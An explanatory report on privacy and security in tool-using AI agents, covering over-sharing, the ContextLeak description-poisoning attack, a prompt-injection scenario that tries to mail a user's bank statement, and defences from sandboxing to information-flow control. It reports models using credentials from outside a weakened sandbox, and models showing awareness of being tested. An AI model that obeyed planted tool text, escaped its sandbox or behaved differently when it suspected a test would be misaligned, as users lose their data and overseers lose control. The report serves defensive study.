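*S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is higher when the user has less reason to trust the recipient, from 0.2 for a program on her own device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

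For example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The model sends the hospital's name and full address to an outside weather service. The name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize replaces all of this with "New York, NY", which is enough for a forecast, and the total falls to 0.

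Li and Xu tested the program on 307 calls written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and it lowered the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. In a separate set of 73 prepared calls, it removed 278 of the 464 private items it detected.

These results exclude items that the program failed to detect. It found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, or 73.9% with an optional language-analysis component.

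The basic version also treats everything in the body of an email as necessary, so it would have left the mention of panic attacks in the message to the manager. An optional check solves this by using GPT-4o to judge whether the task needs each item. The check adds about 0.8 seconds per call and shows the private data to another model. If a different company runs that model, that company also receives the data.

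The paper reports that all the rewritten calls remained valid, meaning only that they had the right format and kept every field marked as necessary. When the researchers ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed a required address. In 50 scenarios modelled on another benchmark, only 60% passed the validity check.

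Private data is hard to withhold from a map service because the service may need it to answer the request. A user who wants directions to a rehabilitation clinic must either reveal the clinic's location or settle for directions to the neighbourhood. A program cannot make that choice for her without knowing what she would accept.

### Why consent to a tool doesn't cover every call

A user who consents to a tool decides who may receive her data, but not what each call may contain. When the user installed the mail tool, she agreed that it could send messages for her. She couldn't have decided then whether a message about an invoice could include her mother's diagnosis, because neither the message nor the invoice existed yet.

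The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity can be used to judge each tool call. It holds that data should flow in the ways people would expect from the setting in which they shared it. A patient who gives a clinic her diagnosis for treatment expects the clinic to share it with her insurer but not with a currency converter. The diagnosis is equally sensitive in both cases, so judging a call requires considering the recipient and the purpose as well as whether the data is labeled "private".

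Fu and Fu apply this idea to individual values within a call. Their program, ArguShield, checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this tool is a proper recipient for this purpose. Fixed rules then produce one of three decisions:

- *Keep* sends the value. It has to pass all three checks, as the invoice total does when it goes to the converter.
- *Ask* holds the value back until the user approves it. This applies to data that could help with the task but that the user has not cleared for this recipient, such as a phone number from her stored profile.
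- *Hide* removes the value because the task doesn't support it or the tool should not have it.

With ArguShield, the rate of unauthorised release fell to 9% on everyday tasks and 6% on high-risk ones. Task success was 97%, assuming that the user says yes to every question, and the release rates exclude any data released with the user's approval. Real users may refuse to release data that a task needs or, after enough questions, approve releases that they should have refused.

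### Profiles joined across tools

A company that receives many tool calls can learn more about a person than any single call contains, even if each call carries only the data its tool needs. Some companies could already do this in 2024. Wu and colleagues found the advertising Action AdIntelli in 3.5% of the GPTs that had Actions. It received the GPT's name and description along with keywords from the conversation, and the company behind it could have connected what the same person told a shopping assistant and a travel planner. WebPilot, the browsing plugin in Rehberger's 2023 attack, had become the most common third-party Action and appeared alongside 63 other Actions. The study doesn't show that either company combined the data.

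*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a company could infer. The researchers created 1,000 artificial users with 17 attributes each. For each user, an agent carried out one task in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. It made 67,950 calls to real MCP tools in total. Four language models then guessed the users' attributes from the calls and results, without seeing the conversations. For example, a preference for certain travel times might suggest a user's religion.

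| What the guessing model saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No calls | 17.97% |
| All calls from one task | 26.25% |
| All calls from the same user's four tasks | 32.77% |

A single MCP server has access only to the calls it receives. The last two rows apply to a gateway, a service that carries the calls to all the tools. The last row also requires the gateway to link the four tasks to the same person.

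The calls almost never revealed who a user was. Only 35 of 16,000 attempts to guess specific identifiers were correct. But the researchers had kept personal identifiers out of the tasks, and real users often include them. They had also written each task to suit the artificial user's profile, which may have made the attributes easier to guess than in real life. The experiment supports the claim that linking calls reveals more, but the exact percentages may not apply to real users.

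Separate operators can also match their records if both receive the same detail, such as a home address. In 13 tasks with several calls, ToolMinimize reduced these shared details from 17 to 5.

Sometimes the agent itself infers private information by combining data from several tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes an agent that connects several harmless pieces of information, including a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid, and concludes that the user may be planning to join a competitor. It includes this in a report to the user's manager, although no single tool had revealed the plan. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the conclusions an agent draws, because limits on each tool cannot prevent such inferences.

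### Data passed on after the call

Tools may pass on the data they receive. Wu and colleagues found two Actions, from Zapier and JustPaid, that could load other Actions while running. A user who had looked up every service listed for a GPT that used either one still would not have known all the possible recipients. OpenAI let users delete their data, but the researchers note that this may not have removed copies on other companies' servers.

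Agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, often with the full conversation, even when the second agent needs little of it. The second agent may then put the data into its own tool calls. In 15 prepared scenarios of this kind, ToolMinimize reduced the average privacy cost, measured by its own score, from 12.6 to zero.

Servers can also expose data by accident. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (June 2026), Yan, Xu and colleagues examined the code of 10,655 MCP servers without running it. Their program searched for sensitive values, such as passwords and email addresses, and traced whether the code could put them in a log, an outside request or a tool's result. For example, a server might include an access key in an error message that ends up in the model's context.

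The program flagged 1,317 servers (12.4%). The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and confirmed 192. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but they sampled only flagged servers, so the sample could not have contained any.

Most of the problems were in logs. The program found 1,110 servers that wrote credentials or similar secrets to a log or screen in plain text, and 628 that did the same with personal data such as email addresses. At most 53 servers, or 0.5% of the total, sent sensitive data to an outside service or returned it as a tool result. The paper's title overstates how far most of these leaks travel. A log on the user's own laptop is much less risky than one a company collects from all its customers.

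One of the paper's three case studies is also questionable. It describes a server that sends a Brave Search API key in the header of a web request. Services that issue such keys are designed to receive them this way, so the example shows normal authentication unless the request goes to someone other than Brave.

### Getting the model to hand over its context

Over-sharing also gives a malicious tool's author information from the current request and conversation, which code alone cannot obtain because it is in the host's context. Hu and colleagues' malicious tools could read files and send their inputs to an attacker, but they could not influence how much of this information the model put in their arguments.

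*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap with a tool's name and description. The description presents the tool as a natural first step for any task and states that it needs complete information to give reliable results. Unlike most poisoned descriptions from 2025, it contains no obvious command and does not mention other tools' data. The model fills in the arguments as it would for a legitimate tool, and the malicious tool's code sends them to the attacker.

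To find effective wording, the researchers trained a language model to write descriptions and tested them on an agent with 800 simulated users. A description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool and one point if the agent called it, plus up to one more point for how closely the arguments matched the hidden context. The attacker needs a copy of the agent but no access to the victim's.

In tests with new simulated users, an agent running Qwen3 8B called the tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's request, and the arguments copied the request almost word for word. When the target was the conversation history, the agent called the tool in 89% of cases, and the copies were somewhat less exact. The same descriptions also worked on models not used in the training. GPT-5.1, for example, called the tool in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the target.

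These agents usually had only three to five benign tools. In a test closer to real use, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20 tools to choose from and called the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. The researchers changed the model, the host and the number of tools together, so the test doesn't show which change lowered the rate. When Claude Code called the malicious tool, it still passed most of the targeted text in the arguments.

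All the tests began with the malicious tool already installed. In most successful attacks, the agent called no other tool, so the user's task probably went undone. That might have made her suspicious. The attack took what the user had typed and the names of her tools, but not the contents of files or emails that other tools had fetched.

Jia and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. Four detectors, including Ant Group's MCPScan, examined 200 of the malicious descriptions and missed at least 97% of them. The descriptions were hard to tell from legitimate ones, since many legitimate tools also work better with more context.

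The other defence used models trained to resist planted instructions. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, reduced how often the agent called the tool from 43% to 10% or less when the target was the user's request. A third, Meta-SecAlign, made little difference. The paper attributes the improvement to the first two models' weaker tool use. The arguments they passed to tools did get worse, but their rate of choosing the correct tool fell only from 18% to 15% and 17%. The original model, Llama 3 8B, was already so poor at choosing tools that the experiment is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a good agent.

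The researchers suggest checking the arguments for private context before sending them, as ToolMinimize and ArguShield do, but did not test either program. ToolMinimize might be less effective against this attack because it relies partly on a tool's own schema to decide what the tool needs, and the attacker writes that schema. It flags schemas that mark every field as required, but an attacker could avoid this by adding one optional field.

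## Defences and how well they hold, 2024 to 2026

ToolMinimize and ArguShield reduce the private data in a call that the model has already chosen to make. Most other defences try to prevent the wrong call or limit the damage it can do. The four-tool assistant shows how they differ. Its user wants a hotel's room price converted to euros and mailed to her sister, but a comment on the hotel's page contains an instruction to mail the user's bank statement to a stranger.

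### Human approval

The oldest defence is to ask the user before a tool runs, as OpenAI required of some plugins in 2023. The user in the example could stop the theft when the assistant asks to open her bank statement, which has nothing to do with a hotel room, or when it asks to write to a stranger. She could not stop a malicious currency converter whose own code reads her files, because the dialog would show only an amount and two currencies. Approval also requires a host that shows the whole call, which Cursor's dialogs did not do in April 2025.

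Most open-source host applications never ask for the user's approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. The study began with 21,355 repositories from its searches, excluded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, and used GPT-5 to identify the real host applications. GPT-5-mini then read the most relevant files in each project and recorded its controls.

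| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs tool activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance | 77.2% |
| Blocks a call until the user approves it | 37.2% |
| Has all three | 32.3% |
| Has neither an enable list nor approval | 20.0% |
| Has none of the three | 3.5% |

An enable list would help in the hotel example only if the user thought to switch off the file reader first. If all four tools were on, the list would not stop the theft.

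The applications handle tool calls differently, even when they do similar work. NextChat, a chat program, passes the model's request directly to the tool and only logs it. ChatMCP shows a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call.

GPT-5-mini's labels matched the researchers' in 98.3% of cases on the 50 projects used to develop the categories, and in 96.5% on another 30. The labels are therefore probably sound, but the 37.2% doesn't measure how many users get asked, because the study gives a project with ten stars the same weight as one with thousands and leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop, which asks by default. About 31% of the applications are developers' testing tools or infrastructure, where a dialog may serve little purpose. On the other hand, the 37.2% includes applications such as 5ire, which lets users approve a tool permanently.

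Users are tempted to grant permanent approval because the permission prompts add up. The hotel task alone needs three calls, and a long coding job may need hundreds. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that these prompts cause alert fatigue and rely on the user understanding what, say, a shell command will do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that dialogs people click through may create only an illusion of oversight. Neither publication measures how often users approve a harmful call. The concern is reasonable, and the GitHub leak of 2025 depended on such a user, but the size of the effect in agents remains unknown.

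A host can ask fewer questions by limiting them to actions that are serious or hard to undo, as the Forum recommends. In the example, the host would show only one dialog, for the email. This would still catch the theft, but not the opening of the statement.

Logs can help someone reconstruct a theft afterwards, but they don't block it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a host runtime in which the model only proposes actions, while the host authorises them and keeps a replayable record. The paper matches each threat with a control, such as a confirmation step for deletions and structured logs for disputes over which call caused a failure, but claims no formal guarantees.

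### Checks on tools

Checking a tool before adding it to the set could stop the malicious converter, which approval dialogs miss. It doesn't protect against the comment on the hotel's page, because the web reader is a legitimate tool and would pass the check.

Scanners for malicious code have performed poorly so far, as Hu and colleagues' tests showed. A capability audit has an easier task because it only lists what a server can do, such as run commands or write files. The user then decides whether, for example, a currency converter should be able to do those things.

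*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) introduces an audit program called mcp-sec-audit. Its static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for telltale words and patterns. Its dynamic part runs the server in a closed container, sends it hostile inputs and records which files, commands and network connections the server uses.

The program flagged 367 of 491 poisoned tools from MCPTox (74.7%). The paper reports a 100% detection rate "when capability indicators are present", but the program works by looking for those indicators, so this result is nearly true by definition. The program rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk, so a user who acted only on medium or high ratings would have ignored nearly all of them.

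The second test used nine servers that another team had deliberately made vulnerable.

| Method | Python servers flagged | JavaScript servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Dynamic | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |

The static part missed all the JavaScript servers because it can't analyse that language. The perfect dynamic result is less impressive because five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from planted instructions to outdated packages. The monitor may have reacted to something common to all five, such as starting up, in which case a harmless server might have scored the same. Neither test included a harmless server, so the false alarm rate can't be calculated from the results.

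Pinning addresses the rug pull. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a fingerprint (usually a hash) of its description and compares it with the current text each time the server connects. If they differ, the host prompts the user to approve the tool again. Unlike a scanner, this comparison requires no judgement, and it would have detected the changed description in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration. It doesn't detect a description that was malicious from the start, or a change to the code alone, as with `postmark-mcp`. Pinning the package version as well prevents such code changes on local servers, but a remote operator can still change the code without changing the description.

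A signature also proves who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since. A host that expected Postmark's signature would have rejected the impostor. But the unknown developer of the converter can sign his own tool, and an attacker who steals a publisher's signing key can sign in that publisher's name. Both methods also have ongoing drawbacks. Honest developers update their tools often, so pinning either produces more approval dialogs or leaves users on old versions with known flaws.

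According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies point users to directories of vetted tools while still letting them add their own. Vetting would probably keep out the converter until its author passed a review, but it narrows the choice of tools that made MCP attractive.

### Training the model

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions and teach them to give the user's words priority over text that tools return. If the model ignored the comment on the hotel's page, the user would not need a dialog or a better scanner. The training adds no steps for the user and protects her whichever set of tools she uses with the model.

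By 2026 the results had improved greatly. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test by Gray Swan, a security company. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, other tool use and operating graphical interfaces. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The value for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

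| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison, including the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it comes from a competitor.

With a single attempt, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

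1 − (1 − 0.002)*ᵏ*,

or 3.0% for 15 attempts and 18% for 100. The measured 2.0% is a little lower than that, which suggests that some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them. Still, a low rate per attempt offers limited comfort when an attacker can post the same comment on thousands of pages.

Another test in the same system card evaluated the models in a browser. Without extra protection, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, The Decoder reports. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test but better in this one, so a model's robustness with one set of tools does not reliably predict its robustness with another.

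Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with Auto Mode, which adds two safeguards outside the model. One scans incoming text for planted instructions before the model reads it, and the other reviews risky actions before they run. With both on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result does not show how many legitimate actions the safeguards blocked.

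In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

These scores depend on which attacks the testers chose. In 2025, researchers tested published defences against attackers who studied each defence and rewrote their texts to get round it. The defences did much worse than in their original evaluations, which mostly used fixed attack texts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

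Test results may also become less reliable for predicting how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that their outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict. A model might resist a planted comment in a suspected test but obey it in ordinary use, though the report doesn't show that this has happened.

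Training models to ignore instructions planted in web pages and emails may not teach them to ignore malicious instructions in tool descriptions, which GPT-5 often obeyed in MCP Security Bench. Training also cannot stop malicious code that runs inside a tool. If a converter tool is malicious, even a model that never follows instructions from untrusted sources would send it the amount to convert and let it run.

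### Isolation and least privilege

Neither people nor models catch every attack, so other defences limit what a misled agent can reach. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey work on these defences in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and conclude that agents become safer when the system enforces the boundaries instead of relying on instructions in a prompt.

IsolateGPT, whose designers include Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner from the 2023 plugin study, gives each tool its own model instance and memory. A trusted hub passes requests between these compartments and can ask the user before data moves between them. In the example, the comment reaches only the web reader's compartment, which doesn't contain the bank statement and cannot call the file reader. To get the statement, that compartment would have to send a request through the hub, where it would be easy to notice.

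The hotel task itself crosses two boundaries, because the price must pass from the web reader to the converter and then to the mail tool. A planted false price could take the same route. Each crossing may also require another question to the user or another model call, so tasks that combine many tools lose the most speed and convenience.

Progent keeps the shared context but restricts the agent's tool calls. A developer or user writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and a program checks every call against them. For the hotel task, the rules could forbid the file reader and allow the mail tool to write only to the sister's address. The model might still follow the comment's instructions, but the program would block both harmful calls.

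But someone has to write those rules, and few users could list in advance every call a long task will need. A language model can draft them from the user's request before it reads any outside text. The task fails if the draft is too strict, and an attacker can exploit any unnecessary calls it allows.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version of least privilege, in which an agent gets each permission only for the step that needs it and loses it straight afterwards. The Forum says this would be awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Some developers also offer a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, which would suit the hotel search but not the email to her sister.

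Isolation has to contain the model as well as the tools. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These conditions encouraged escapes, so the rates don't represent normal work. But the results show that a capable model may use a gap in its sandbox to finish a task, even without an attacker's prompting.

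### The Brown University design for unknown code

A sandbox around a whole server usually has one fixed set of rules, which doesn't suit a file tool that should write to one folder today and another tomorrow. Adam and colleagues at Brown University propose a design that changes the rules with every call and works for tools whose code the user has never seen.

They begin with what they call a tool's effects, meaning its actions on the outside world, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. Their example is a tool that saves a file, as its description promises, but also sends statistics about its use to the developer. The design would handle it as follows:

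1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists every effect that the code could have. This list, the synopsis, includes the undisclosed network connection.
2. The developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts rules from the host. A second analysis checks that no effect lacks a sandbox and that the code cannot alter the rules on their way there.
3. When the host connects to the server, it receives the synopsis.
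4. Before each call, the host compares the synopsis with the user's policy for the current task. If the policy rules out an effect altogether and no sandbox controls it, the host refuses the call.
5. Otherwise the host sends the call together with its rules, for example that the tool may write only to the project folder. The sandbox enforces them as the tool runs.

Neither code analysis nor sandboxing would be enough alone. Code analysis finds the write to disk, but it can't determine which folder the model will specify. A sandbox can check the folder when the write happens, but only if the developer has set one up.

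The researchers built a prototype for servers written in Rust and tested it on three recorded sessions, each with a harmless and a harmful variant. In the first, the user wants to save a key in a project folder and change a startup file. In the harmful variant, the model saves the key in the wrong place. In the second session, the file tool secretly reports its use while the user works on confidential code. In the third, the agent publishes a project that contains either harmless settings or a real access key.

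| Protection | Right decisions out of 6 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Allows all three harmful variants |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 3 | Blocks the wanted change to the startup file; allows the secret reporting and the published key |
| Code analysis alone | 5 | Blocks the wanted file changes |
| Code analysis and sandboxes | 6 | None |

In the third session, data leaked between non-malicious tools without an attacker. The researchers saw Claude Haiku 4.5 copy a settings file containing a key and then publish the whole project. Blocking all network access would have prevented the leak, but also made publishing impossible.

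The designers chose the six cases themselves, so the results show that the idea can work but not how often it would. The researchers also assumed that the prototype had a correct policy for every step, supplied by what the paper calls an oracle. Writing such policies is the hard part, as it is with Progent. Many MCP servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where code analysis is less reliable than in Rust and would block more legitimate calls.

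In the hotel example, the synopsis would show if the converter reads files. If the converter only contacts its exchange-rate service, a sandbox could restrict it to that address. The design requires work from the tool's developer, whom the user doesn't know, though a host could refuse any tool without a synopsis. For a remote server, the host also needs proof that the running program matches the analysed code, which requires special hardware. The prototype controls web access only by domain, so it can't let a tool read posts on a social network while forbidding it to write them.

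### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels every piece of data and checks the labels before a tool acts. It can block the email with the bank statement even if no person or software has detected that the comment is an attack.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system of this kind developed at Microsoft. Each item carries two labels. The integrity label is trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**), depending on who could have written it. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

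When data mix, the result takes the stricter label. With ⊔ for the combination of two labels,

**T** ⊔ **U** = **U**,

so a single untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. For readers, the combination keeps only those whom both labels allow:

*R*(*a* ⊔ *b*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*).

If the user and her sister may read the travel plans but only the user may read the bank statement, then only the user may read an email that draws on both.

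In a simple agent with these labels, the attack would end like this:

1. The user's request enters the context with the label **T**.
2. The web reader returns the hotel page. Anyone can comment there, so the host labels the text **U**, and the context becomes **U**.
3. The model obeys the comment and reads the bank statement, which only the user may see.
4. The model writes a call to the mail tool with the stranger's address. The policy permits email only from a trusted context and only to people who may read the contents. The call fails on both counts.

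The first rule would also block the email to her sister, because the model writes that email after reading the page. A label system that does nothing more would make the assistant useless for any task that starts on the web and ends with an email.

#### Hiding the page from the model that plans

FIDES and CaMeL, a similar 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, use an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, so the separate model that plans and calls tools never sees it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data from tainting the planning model's context.

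In FIDES, the hotel task would go as follows:

1. The web reader fetches the page. The host stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context stays **T**.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the room price. The system forces the answer into a fixed format, here a number, which leaves no room for an instruction.
3. The planning model passes the price to the converter and the result to the mail tool. It takes the sister's address from the user's request.
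4. The host checks the labels. The context is still trusted, and the policy can accept an untrusted number in the message because a number can do little harm. The email goes out.

The comment can't redirect the email, because the model that sets the recipient never receives the comment. The comment could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong price.

CaMeL instead turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted, Python-like language, according to the Frontier Model Forum. For the hotel task, the program would fetch the page, extract the price, convert it and email the result. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks each call against the policy before executing it. If the hotel page supplied an email address, the interpreter would have a record that it came from the web and could refuse to use it as a recipient.

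#### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that records both completed tasks and successful attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planning model isn't enough on its own.

With policy enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The gain comes from hiding untrusted text, which keeps the context clean enough for later calls. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, because handling variables complicates the model's work. The gains under enforcement therefore don't show that a protected agent is more useful than an unprotected one. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may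 handle variables better.

Some tasks don't fit the scheme. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed series of tool calls solves it whatever the data turn out to be. In symbols, let *S*(*d*) be the set of call sequences that solve the task when the stored data are *d*. The task is data independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over all possible *d*. "Forward this page to my sister" qualifies. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" doesn't, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs. If colleagues can add entries, the list is untrusted, and the agent must either leave it unread or read it and lose the right to take serious actions. Users would probably want an assistant for just this sort of errand.

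#### What the guarantees assume

FIDES's guarantees depend on a threat model that treats tool descriptions as trusted, an assumption that a mixed tool set easily breaks. A poisoned description would enter the planning model's context labelled **T**, and the model could follow it with full rights. The confidentiality labels would still keep the bank statement from a stranger, but a shadowing description could redirect any email whose contents the policy lets outsiders read.

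The labels also have to be right. A company that builds all its own tools can label its customer database confidential and its web search untrusted. With third-party tools, somebody must choose a label for the converter's result and decide which data the converter may receive. If the developer chooses, the user has to trust the developer. If the host labels every third-party result untrusted as a precaution, more of the user's tasks will fail. MCP's optional labels for tools don't solve this, because a server can declare any label, even a false one.

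The formal guarantee covers only data that pass directly from one value to another, not everything an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent opens one website when the user's balance is high and another when it is low, the websites' owners could learn something about the balance even though no call contains it. Such leaks would be slow and hard to arrange. Costa and colleagues consider the guarantee sufficient against most practical injection attacks.

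### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a much simpler restriction in October 2025. Under its "Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes input that strangers can write.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is wider than his "way to communicate externally" because it also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to supervise it, for instance by approving the agent's actions.

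The four-tool assistant breaks the rule several times over, and its mail tool alone has all three properties. If the file reader were removed, the converter sandboxed and the mail tool limited to sending, the agent would have properties A and C but nothing private to leak beyond the request itself. It also couldn't look up her sister's address in old emails.

The rule forbids many of the jobs people want agents to do, at least without supervision. An agent could not use company records to answer emails from new customers, or sort public bug reports while working on private code. It could read the inbox and write a summary for the user (A and B), or send the user's own figures to her accountant (B and C), but these tasks are less useful.

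The Frontier Model Forum discusses banning the full trifecta for riskier uses, and it too warns that this would make agents less useful. It suggests milder measures than removing a tool, such as letting a mail agent read only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. This blocks the route that Rehberger's 2023 ChatGPT attack used to leak an email summary, while letting the agent keep its web reader.

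Two agents that each follow the rule can break it together. If one reads strangers' emails and writes a summary, and a second acts on that summary with access to files and outgoing mail, instructions planted in an email may pass into the summary and reach the second agent. The rule also allows a single agent to have A and C, and planted text could make that agent send insulting messages to the user's relatives.

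### Attacks and defences compared

The table summarises the mechanisms and tests described so far. Its entries are judgements about what each defence can do when set up well, not measured rates.

| Attack | Human approval | Checks on tools | Model training | Isolation and least privilege | Information-flow control | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a web page or email | Works if the user reads a complete dialog | No effect | Works most of the time in recent models | Limits the damage | Blocks harmful calls if labels and policies are right | Prevents most data theft, not unwanted actions |
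| Poisoned or shadowing description | Works if the dialog shows the changed argument | Scanners catch some | Uncertain; older models often obeyed | Limits the damage | Outside FIDES's guarantee, which trusts descriptions | Helps only if descriptions count as strangers' text |
| Rug pull | No effect unless the host reports the change | Pinning catches changed descriptions, not remote code | As for poisoned descriptions | Limits the damage | As for poisoned descriptions | As for poisoned descriptions |
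| Malicious code in a tool | No effect after installation | Scanners catch some, with many false alarms | No effect | A sandbox limits what the code can reach | Limits the data that the tool receives | Little effect |
| Faulty permission check in a server | Works if the harmful argument is visible | Testing finds some | The model may refuse some calls | A sandbox limits what the flaw exposes | Can block calls that strangers' text has shaped | Little effect on the flaw itself |
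| Over-sharing with an honest tool | Works if the user notices the extra data | No effect | Privacy instructions reduce it but cost completed tasks | Little effect | Works if labels name the permitted recipients | No effect |

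## Who must enforce the boundary, March 2025 to December 2026

Someone has to put each of these defences in place. A host's developer can sandbox local servers, a server's developer can check who is calling, and a registry can refuse a package. The MCP specification divides part of this work among them, and its maintainers have revised the division four times since the first version in November 2024. They concede in their documentation that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", which the US National Security Agency quotes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

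### Four rounds of sign-in rules

The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no authorization framework. A remote server could require a key, but its developer had to work out how. The March 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists the first framework, based on the OAuth 2.1 standard, along with the optional tool labels. Developers have since filed five proposals for more labels, according to *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026).

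| Revision | Main new requirements | What stayed optional or recommended | Attack addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | All authorization | None |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; encrypted sign-in; checks on the address that receives the sign-in code | Authorization itself; expiry and rotation of tokens | Theft of sign-in codes |
| June 2025 | The client names the server a token is for, and the server checks it | Authorization itself | A malicious server collecting tokens for another server |
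| November 2025 | A server must reject requests from web origins it doesn't allow | Authorization itself; a new way to identify clients; consent in steps | Web pages calling local servers; theft of overly broad tokens |
| July 2026 | The client checks which authorization server answered, if the answer names one | Authorization itself; naming the authorization server in the answer | Sign-in codes sent to the wrong authorization server |

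Model Context Protocol (2025) made PKCE compulsory for all clients in March. After a user signs in, the browser passes a short-lived code back to the client, which exchanges it for a token. Without PKCE, someone who intercepted the code might exchange it first. PKCE requires the client to generate a secret, send a value derived from it when sign-in begins, and present the secret itself to get the token.

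The March rules allowed one server both to provide tools and to sign users in. In June the maintainers moved sign-in to a separate authorization server, so tool developers no longer had to write their own login code, which is easy to get wrong. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, summarised the change on the day it was made.

Every revision of the Model Context Protocol has left authorization optional. The specification "strongly" recommends it for servers that handle a user's emails, documents or databases, but a server without it still conforms. Padilla found that most tested public servers lacked OAuth, but this is not evidence that they broke the specification.

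The November 2025 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) contains two changes that help with mixed tool sets. One changes how an authorization server identifies the program requesting access. Under the older method, any program could register itself on the spot. The newer method identifies a client by a web address where its developer publishes a description, which proves that the developer controls the domain. This works less well for desktop programs, because an attacker's program on the user's machine can present a genuine client's address and wait on a local port for the authorization code. The consent screen will show the genuine client's name.

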